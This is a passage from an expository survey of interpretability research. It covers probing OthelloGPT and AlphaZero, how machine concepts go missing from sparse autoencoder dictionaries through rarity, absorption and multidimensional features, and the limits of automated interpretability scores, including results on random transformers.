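This probe uses 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It is 99% accurate and has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Much of the reduction is automatic, because only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square are enough. But the probe has fewer parameters than even two directions per square would need, which suggests that the squares share some structure. When Lee and colleagues plotted the square vectors, they could make out the rows and columns of the board. They suggest that the single directions may be projections of a richer structure. If so, a list with separate entries for D3 and D4 can be correct in every entry and still leave out how the model relates the squares to each other.

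The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped, in addition to which disc is on each square. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can detect these flips with an F1 of up to 0.97. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a square, the model's predictions changed roughly as if that disc had not been flipped. Measured against the board without the flip, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The researchers call this encoding unexpected, and a list of the discs on each square would not include it.

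Others have added to the list since. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses probes for whether a player has just played on a square. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing and moving out of turn. They haven't tested whether the model uses the directions these probes found. But four years after Li and colleagues introduced the model, researchers were still finding new things to probe for, even though Othello has only a few rules and the model is tiny by current standards.

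### Chess concepts that people lacked

Every Othello player knows what a flipped disc is, so that feature was missing from the list only because nobody had thought to include it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a harder case. It learned chess only by playing against itself and plays better than any human, so it may have learned concepts that people don't have.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They defined every concept in advance as a function computed from the position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Some concepts came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote 116 more. They trained linear probes for each concept at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. The probes recovered many concepts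 at least in part.

For many concepts, probe accuracy rose until about the tenth of the network's twenty blocks, then stayed level. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks are either selecting the move or "computing features outside our concept set". Their probes can't distinguish between these possibilities because they test only for concepts in the set.

Some human concepts also fitted AlphaZero less well as it got stronger. Its representation of threats first became more like Stockfish's during training, then less so. After about 100,000 of the million training steps, Stockfish's score for material became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may have replaced these concepts with better ones, or it may have stopped storing them in a form that a linear probe can read. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, ends with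 the question of whether researchers can go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to do so by searching for concepts without a list. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so for any position there is a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, and looked for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries such that

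$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations for the preferred and the rejected line. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality goes the other way.

Many vectors that satisfy these conditions are useless. They may fit only one position or represent something every chess player knows. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. As the student, they used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that had agreed with the full version's choice of move less than 20% of the time. They trained it on the full version's preferred moves in other positions that fitted the vector, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the examples they show, students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games,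 which is good evidence that the vectors capture something general.

The researchers also tested whether each concept was new, by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. At one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. They kept a concept's vector only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

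Finally, they tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new ones on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
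| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but three of them had only 12 puzzles per stage and the fourth had 16. Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions from AlphaZero's games, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty.

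In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to e3. A grandmaster given the same position moved the bishop straight to e3. This player found none of AlphaZero's four plans for the concept before studying its analysis, and two out of four afterwards. Provoking a weakness with a bishop is familiar in human chess, but the researchers thought the queen sacrifice that the weakness makes possible several moves later was potentially new. The grandmasters in the study called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

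AlphaZero's concepts may not be entirely new. It may mostly combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, or use them in positions where a human player wouldn't consider them. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero is more flexible because it never learned rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early. But even a new combination of old ideas would be missing from a list of standard chess concepts.

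The study doesn't show how common such features are. Its method can find only concepts that correspond to a single direction and help explain a plan. The teachability test also removes anything the student network can't learn from examples, whether noise or a real feature that is too difficult.

### Concepts without a word

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say the concepts they found are difficult to label without oversimplifying. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone find the right move.

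*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that this problem is general. Its premise is that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and even those that seem familiar probably differ from ours in detail. Using an existing word for such a concept hides the difference. OpenAI researchers, for example, found a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would have been better, because it would remind people that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. Likewise, a latent with a middling F1 for "positive sentiment" may be an excellent detector of something that only overlaps with it, like the "sports ball" latent that seemed to detect tennis.

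Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for machine concepts and for human concepts that we want machines to understand. In a small demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word stood for a human idea of how long a response should be, another for diversity among responses, and a third for the model's own standard of a good response. People can use these words in ordinary prompts. The demonstration shows that a new word can be attached to a concept, but not that language models have many concepts for which we lack words.

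Hewitt and colleagues discuss the opposing view that the gap will close by itself. Language models share many more human concepts than they did a few years ago, and larger models trained on more data may come to share nearly all of them. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but will widen again as machines surpass it. They also point out that a meaningless change to a prompt can completely change a model's response, and that nobody can explain this in terms of human concepts.

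The AlphaZero research gives the opposing view some support. McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in a network that had never seen a human game. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so one would expect it to share even more of our concepts. However, they tested only for human concepts, so they could not have found any others. Their results show that the overlap is large, but not how much of what the network uses lies outside it. Hewitt and colleagues don't estimate that either.

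Another objection is that longer descriptions can do the job of new words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but say that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. That is a serious drawback for communication but less so for scoring a dictionary, because a concept can be listed without a name as long as a person or program can label examples of it reliably, as with "can the player to move give check?" The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples, so people could perhaps learn to label a concept that they can't put into words, though somebody would have to discover it first.

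### Concepts that a model encodes but does not use

A concept list can make a dictionary look better than it is, as well as worse. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a model's activations, including any information in them that the model never uses. A latent may therefore get credit for matching a listed concept that has no effect on what the model does.

Li and colleagues' network with random weights is a simple example. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time, so it clearly wasn't using the board to choose moves. Linear probes could still classify up to 73% of squares correctly from its activations, compared with 53% for always guessing "empty", because some information about the moves survives even random processing. (Nanda and colleagues report only about 35% for their own random network, so the figure seems to depend on the set-up.)

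It's harder to tell what a trained model uses. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and others on an Othello model trained on championship games. For two openings that lead to the same board, the model predicts a move after one but rejects it after the other. Replacing even a small share of the moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude that probes can read the board from a model almost perfectly even if the model probably relies on memorised patterns.

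Garg found a similar problem with probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes are 94% to 98% accurate, but a simple classifier that uses only short sequences in the conversation's text gets 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these attributes. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether the model represents these attributes, let alone uses them.

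Garg recommends reporting how much of the possible improvement over a simple baseline a probe achieves:

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

The ceiling is the best score possible from the model's full input. Garg trained probes on scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, to predict a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The probes explained 81% of the variation in one dataset and 57% in another. But a baseline that used only how thoroughly the cells had been sequenced explained 60% in the first dataset and 13% in the second. The probes therefore achieved similar shares of the possible improvement from the baseline to the ceiling, 57% and 52%.

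A high share wouldn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the concept in the activations and see whether the output changes. Schut and colleagues did this with known chess strategies before looking for new ones. They found that pushing AlphaZero's activations along a strategy's vector could help it solve more puzzles that required that strategy.

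The board's importance in the Othello model seems to depend on the stage of the game. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which linear probes got all 64 squares right, and the first layer at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. If the model worked out the moves from the complete board, the board should come first. But from about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes came first, and probes could read the complete board only from later layers. This became more common towards the end of the game.

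Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler clues may be enough late in the game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move. But changing the board directions in these positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, with only 0.11 errors on average. So the model still uses its representation of the board, but apparently doesn't need all of it to find the legal moves. A latent that matches a disc on the board would get the same F1 whether or not the model needed that disc to choose its move.

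## Features that are missing from the learned dictionary

A dictionary can also lack a latent for a feature that the model uses. The feature may have been too rare in the autoencoder's training text, it may not be a single direction, or a more specific latent may partly represent it instead. Some of these absences increase the reconstruction error, but others leave the reconstruction perfect, so researchers notice those only if they already have the concept in mind.

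### Rare features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token, but many latents in the wider dictionaries were dead.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approximate) |
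|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it didn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. This test doesn't separate useless latents from latents for very rare concepts. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of firing in such a sample, so some of the "dead" latents may match real features.

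The report, reissued as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), also describes a test of completeness. The researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude explained what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the widest dictionary.

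This shows that the model has knowledge for which the dictionary has no dedicated latent, but not that the model's middle layer has one feature per borough. The model might store the knowledge in other layers or combine broader features. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

To find out which concepts get a latent, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name appears in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones didn't. For all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

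$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

With 12 million live latents, a concept has to appear about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of being in the dictionary. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably need about a billion live latents.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* offers a speculative explanation based on Zipf's law, which holds that the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. The millionth most common feature would then be a tenth as frequent as the hundred-thousandth. If autoencoders learn common features before rare ones, a dictionary would need ten times as many live latents to reach features a tenth as frequent.

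The rule fits three dictionaries for one layer of one model, and the researchers tested it only on concepts that a single word can express. Even those counts are imperfect, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the element. Nobody can count how often a feature without a name appears. The rule gives good reason to expect that a dictionary lacks many rare features, but it can't identify which ones are missing.

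Whether a feature gets a latent may also depend on how rare it is in the autoencoders' training text rather than in the language model's. The two sets of text were too similar here for the researchers to separate the effects. However, the autoencoders' text left out conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so a feature active only in those conversations could not have gotten a latent.

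Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features the model has, but thought they were likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Claude.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to capture rare concepts by making them more common in the training text. They took a small sample of texts on a subject, searched a large corpus for similar texts, and continued training an existing autoencoder on the results. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million.

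To test whether this helped, they listed the ten tokens that each latent most encourages the language model to output, then calculated what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare tokens than a dictionary given the same amount of extra training on general text. The test uses the model's vocabulary instead of a hand-written concept list, so it can detect only concepts that correspond to a token.

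Muhamed and colleagues also tried removing gender from a classifier that tells professors from nurses. The lowest accuracy among the four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses) was 76.0% with the general dictionaries and 88.5% with the specialised ones. When they retrained the classifier after removing the gender latents, the difference nearly vanished (89.0% against 89.5%). Gender is not a rare concept in biographies, so the result is better evidence that training on relevant text helps than that specialised dictionaries find rare features.

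Their other change was to the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which rare concepts contribute little. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average over $N$ examples with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ controls how much the worst examples count. If two examples have losses of 1 and 5, their average is 3. The formula gives 4.3 when $t$ is 1 and approaches 5 as $t$ grows. In a small model trained on children's stories, this reduced the reconstruction error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error.

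The specialised autoencoder finds its latents without labels, but researchers still have to choose the subject, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a poor sample leads to a poor dictionary. Their method helps with rare features only in fields that researchers already want to examine.

### What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, can be computed without a list of concepts. If it isn't zero, the dictionary has failed to reproduce something in the activation. But the average error is a poor way to detect that a rare feature is missing. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and accounts for half of the variance there. Leaving it out of the dictionary would add only 0.00005 percentage points to the unexplained variance.

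Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the error consists of. They assume that the activation is a sum of feature directions plus a dense remainder, which might be noise or anything else that isn't a sparse sum of directions. If the autoencoder has learned the $m$ most common features, the error has three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i > m} c_i d_i \;+\; \sum_{i \le m} \big(c_i d_i - \hat{c}_i \hat{d}_i\big) \;+\; \text{dense remainder}$$

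The left-hand sum contains the features that have no latent, and the middle sum contains the autoencoder's own errors, such as a latent with a slightly wrong direction or strength.

Researchers can't observe these parts separately, but they can test how much of the error is a linear function of the activation. Suppose there are three features at right angles and the dictionary has perfect latents for two of them. The error is then the third feature's contribution, $c_3 d_3$, which is the projection of $x$ onto $d_3$ and therefore linear in $x$. The autoencoder's own mistakes are harder to predict linearly because they depend on which latents the encoder switches on.

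Engels and colleagues therefore looked for the matrix $B$ that makes $Bx$ as close as possible to the error. They call $Bx$ the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. They used public autoencoders for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B, fitting $B$ on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000. $Bx$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, and linear probes explained between 70% and 95% of its variance.

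In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider dictionaries had less linear error at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. Since wider dictionaries learn more features, Engels and colleagues infer that the features a dictionary hasn't learned are in the linear part of its error. If the trends continue, even a very wide dictionary would still have all of the nonlinear error and some of the linear error. In some other layers, however, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries got wider.

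They checked this interpretation by training new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. This weakly supports their interpretation. If the linear part were mostly features that do not yet have a latent, one might expect a new autoencoder to explain more than 46% of its variance.

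They also tested the method on artificial activations with known contents. They started with an autoencoder's reconstructions, which are sums of known directions, and added two kinds of noise, one to imitate the dense remainder and one to imitate the autoencoder's mistakes. The method's estimates tracked the two kinds of noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built activations from 100,000 random directions, the method gave misleading results even without noise. It therefore relies on the missing features being arranged somewhat like the latents that autoencoders already learn, and nobody can check whether they are.

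When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the language model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. So the nonlinear error contains information that the model uses, though it may contain few features that a wider dictionary could learn.

Two methods removed little of the nonlinear error. A slower and more accurate way of choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the model explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

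Reconstruction error shows that something is missing from the dictionary, but not what it is, or even whether it is a feature. Engels and colleagues found that wide dictionaries have high error on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones, so researchers could read the passages where the error stays high and try to work out what they have in common.

### Features that are not single directions

A latent has one direction and one strength, but a feature may need more than one number to describe it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle and the months as points on another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, for example to work out which day comes four days after Friday.

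If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, each is about 51.4 degrees from the next, and adding four days means turning by about 206 degrees. The position at angle $\theta$ has two coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. No single direction can represent this circular feature, because one coordinate isn't enough to identify a position. Two different positions can have the same cosine, for example.

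A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the seven points perfectly with seven latents, one for each day. This dictionary would get a perfect score on a concept list of the seven days, but as with the Othello squares, it would leave out how its entries relate, because no latent would represent the order of the days. Someone could still recover the order by comparing the latents' directions, since neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart a cosine of −0.90.

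Seven latents are less adequate if the model also uses the points between the days, and the 2024 paper reports that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time. With only one latent active, the reconstruction of a point midway between two days would miss 19% of its squared length. Fourteen evenly spaced latents would reduce the largest such error to 5%. Activating two neighbouring latents together would remove the error but raise L0. A dictionary might therefore use many latents on one circle, which would make the number of latents a poor guide to the number of features.

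A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain the pieces of a circular feature, such as the one for weekdays, without containing the whole circle. Researchers can still find the circle without listing the weekdays in advance. An automatic search found the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by using sparse autoencoders to look for features with more than one dimension.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reopens the question of whether the weekdays form a circle, using Llama-3.1-8B. One experiment uses 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of confidence in each day, and compares the resulting activations with a fitted ring. An equal mixture of two days on opposite sides of the ring would fall near its centre, whereas the activations would stay on the ring if the model represented uncertainty as an intermediate time.

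It is also unclear how common features with several dimensions are. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls them "quite plausible", and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers how features that lie on a manifold (a curve or surface, such as a circle) could change the effect of dictionary size.

### Absorption

Even a common feature that is a single direction can lack a reliable latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows that this happens when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An autoencoder can represent the word with one fewer active latent if the latent for "short" also encodes "starts with S" and the general "starts with S" latent stays off.

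Suppose that the two features have directions of length 1 at right angles, and that each is active with strength 1 on "short".

| On the word "short" | One latent per feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" only |
| Direction of the "short" latent | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of their strengths | 2 | 1.41 |
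| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The strengths sum to 1.41 because the combined arrow has length $\sqrt{2}$. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so reconstruction error can't reveal absorption. Training favours absorption because it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty.

Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data containing four features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents learned all of them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one. The common feature's latent kept the right direction but stopped firing on samples that contained the rarer feature. It fired on 20% of samples instead of 25%, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. The rarer feature's latent combined the directions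 of both features.

The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B. One of its public dictionaries has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though a linear probe classifies the word correctly and the model can name its first letter. Another latent fires on "short" and "SHORT". Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

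To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This experiment located the missing information, so it is much better evidence than a gap between a probe and a latent, which shows only that the best latent lacks some of the listed information.

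To measure absorption across many dictionaries, they used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Train a linear probe to recognise the letter at the start of a word.
2. Find the latent or latents that detect the letter. There may be several, for instance one for capital L and another for lower-case l, and this kind of division doesn't count as absorption.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
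4. For each such word, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's naming the right letter.
5. Count the word as absorbed if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction has a cosine of more than 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is then

$$\frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words starting with the letter that the probe recognises}}$$

If the probe recognises 500 words that start with S and 20 of them meet the conditions in the last step, the rate is 4%.

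Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and some they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. Absorption rates were higher in wider dictionaries and those with a lower L0, but no width or L0 they tried solved the problem.

The rates are probably too low, because the procedure doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also doesn't work after the 17th layer of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to a later token. The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting examples, so the exact rates depend partly on their judgement.

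First letters are convenient because a program can label every word. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter test to compare new autoencoders. But the test covers only 26 concepts, all about spelling, and a rate measured on them may not carry over to features such as deception, where a latent with unexplained gaps would matter far more.

Chanin and colleagues suggest a way to look for absorption without labels. In their artificial data, the absorbing latent's encoder responded only to the specific feature, while its decoder direction also contained the general one. A mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder could therefore hint at absorption in features that nobody has listed, although the two can also differ for other reasons.

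## Scoring features by verbal explanation, and what random controls score

Researchers using automated interpretability, or autointerp, start with a latent instead of searching the dictionary for one that matches a chosen concept. One language model describes what the latent fires on, and another tests the description on more text. Nobody has to list or label concepts, so a latent can score well even if it matches something no researcher had thought of. Paulo and Belrose note in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026) that most evaluations of latents' interpretability work this way.

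### How autointerp works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the procedure:

1. Pick 200 latents at random, leaving out dead ones.
2. For each latent, collect up to 15 of the texts on which it fires most strongly.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read these texts and write a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
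4. Put together a test set of 50 texts on which the latent fires, at varying strengths, and 50 random texts on which it doesn't.
5. Have a separate GPT-4o-mini predict, from the description alone, which of the 100 texts make the latent fire.

The latent's score is the share of correct predictions. If the predictions are right for 40 of the 50 texts where the latent fires and 45 of the 50 where it doesn't, the score is 85/100, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5. The dictionary's score is the average over the sampled latents.

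Versions of this method differ in their prediction task. In simulation, the language model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and researchers compare its predictions with the real strengths. This takes a lot of compute and needs a fairly large model. In detection, the model only predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a text, as in the procedure above. In fuzzing, the model is given a text with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the description identifies the right words as well as the right kind of text.

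### What gets a high score

If a latent fires only on the word "man", the description "the word 'man'" would predict its activations almost perfectly. The latent would therefore score close to 1 whether or not the model uses it for anything interesting.

A description can also be much too broad and still score well, because the latent fires on half of the test texts. Suppose a latent fires only on giraffes, which appear in one text in 10,000, and its description is "animals". If other animals appear in 2% of texts, about one of the 50 random texts will mention an animal, and the latent will score 0.99. But in 10,000 ordinary texts, the description would predict about 201 firings, and only one would be right.

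Latents that are hard to describe score badly even if they matter to the model's computation. A latent for one of the AlphaZero concepts that Schut and colleagues struggled to label would score badly for this reason. If a description covers half of a latent's firings and predicts no false ones, the score is (25 + 50)/100, or 0.75. If the language model can't find a useful description, the score is about 0.5, the same as for a latent that fires at random. The score also depends on which language model writes the description, how many examples it sees and how its instructions are worded, none of which are properties of the dictionary.

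Autointerp grades each latent separately, so features with no latent can't affect the average score. Deleting 90% of a dictionary's latents at random would leave the expected average unchanged, and deleting the lowest-scoring latents would raise it, even if some of them matched real features. Low coverage on a concept list shows that some concept on the list lacks a good match, but a low average over existing latents doesn't show that any feature is missing.

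Absorption can also leave autointerp scores nearly unchanged. If the latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short", the description "words starting with S" would lose a point in fuzzing only if the test happened to include "short". The latent that fires on "short" instead would score even higher, because the description "the word 'short'" predicts its firing perfectly, even though it omits the spelling information in the latent's direction. This may partly explain why wider dictionaries in SAEBench usually had better autointerp scores and worse absorption.

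Predicting whether a latent fires is also easier than predicting everything about it. If descriptions fully captured latents, a language model could predict the latents' values from them, and the original model would still work well with those predictions in place of the real values. Paulo and Belrose report mostly negative results from their earlier attempt at this substitution.

### Testing latents without a description

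Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if the person can't say what the difference is. They reject the usual procedure's assumption that an interpretable latent has a meaning that fits in a short phrase.

In their test, a person or language model sees five short texts with some tokens highlighted. In four of them, the latent fires on the highlighted tokens. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one, and its highlighted tokens are chosen at random. The person or model tries to find the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

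The researchers took the test themselves for 105 latents from autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest tenth of a latent's firings. A third of the latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can probably replace people in this test. However, the researchers weren't ideal subjects because they had designed the test, and they could learn from earlier examples of the same latent, which the language model could not.

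Paulo and Belrose also used the intruder test to study how strongly latents fire, which a yes-or-no description leaves out. They gave Llama 3.1 70B five texts that all activated the same latent, one at a different strength from the rest. The model picked out a very weak firing among very strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong firing among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. If strength measured the degree of some property, one would expect the two tasks to be about equally hard. They found no clear evidence of latents whose strength works this way.

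The intruder test is fairer to latents that are hard to put into words, but people still have to recognise the pattern from a few texts. A latent for a concept completely foreign to us could still score 20%. A latent that fires only on "man" would still pass easily, and the average would still cover only the latents in the dictionary.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

If autointerp scores measure what a model has learned, they should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models, which are transformers, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. These models convert each token into a vector called an embedding, which the layers then process. The paper compared five versions of each model.

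| Version | What the researchers did to the model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | Replaced all the weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but kept the trained weights that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| Step 0 | Used the random weights that the model had before training |
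| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared |

The autoencoders were TopK, with an L0 of 32 and 64 latents per activation dimension. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary and made the predictions used to score them. The score was the AUROC for fuzzing, the chance that a correctly highlighted example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly highlighted one. Guessing gives 0.5.

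For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that autointerp scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Explained variance also tended to be much closer between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text terribly with or without the reconstruction. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the experiments with ten times as much training text, and when they varied the width and L0 for one of the smaller models.

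The control's low score shows that the procedure doesn't give high scores to everything. To score well, a latent needs a consistent relationship to the text, and the control lacks one because a word has a different vector each time it appears. In a random transformer, "man" always starts with the same vector, even though that vector is random rather than learned. An autoencoder can learn to detect it, and a language model can describe the resulting latent perfectly.

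Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for the random models' high scores. One is that text is already sparse before the model does anything to it, and random layers preserve this. Suppose that the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the active features of the text, most of them zero, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the list of active features $z$ the same, so an autoencoder might still recover it. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in a small example with three sparse features in two dimensions, the pattern remained after the data passed through a random network with a nonlinear step.

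The other explanation is that random networks make activations sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues fed random networks sparse artificial data and Gaussian noise with no sparse structure. Autoencoders reconstructed the sparse inputs with far fewer active latents than the noise, but the difference was much smaller for the networks' outputs. Passing real word vectors through a random network also made them easier to reconstruct with few active latents. The researchers don't say which explanation matters more in the Pythia models.

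The measure that separated trained from random models best was how widely each latent's firing is spread over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, over the texts on which it fires most strongly. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

$H$ is 0 if the latent fires only on "man", and 3 if it fires equally on eight different tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, because many latents fired on only one or a few tokens.

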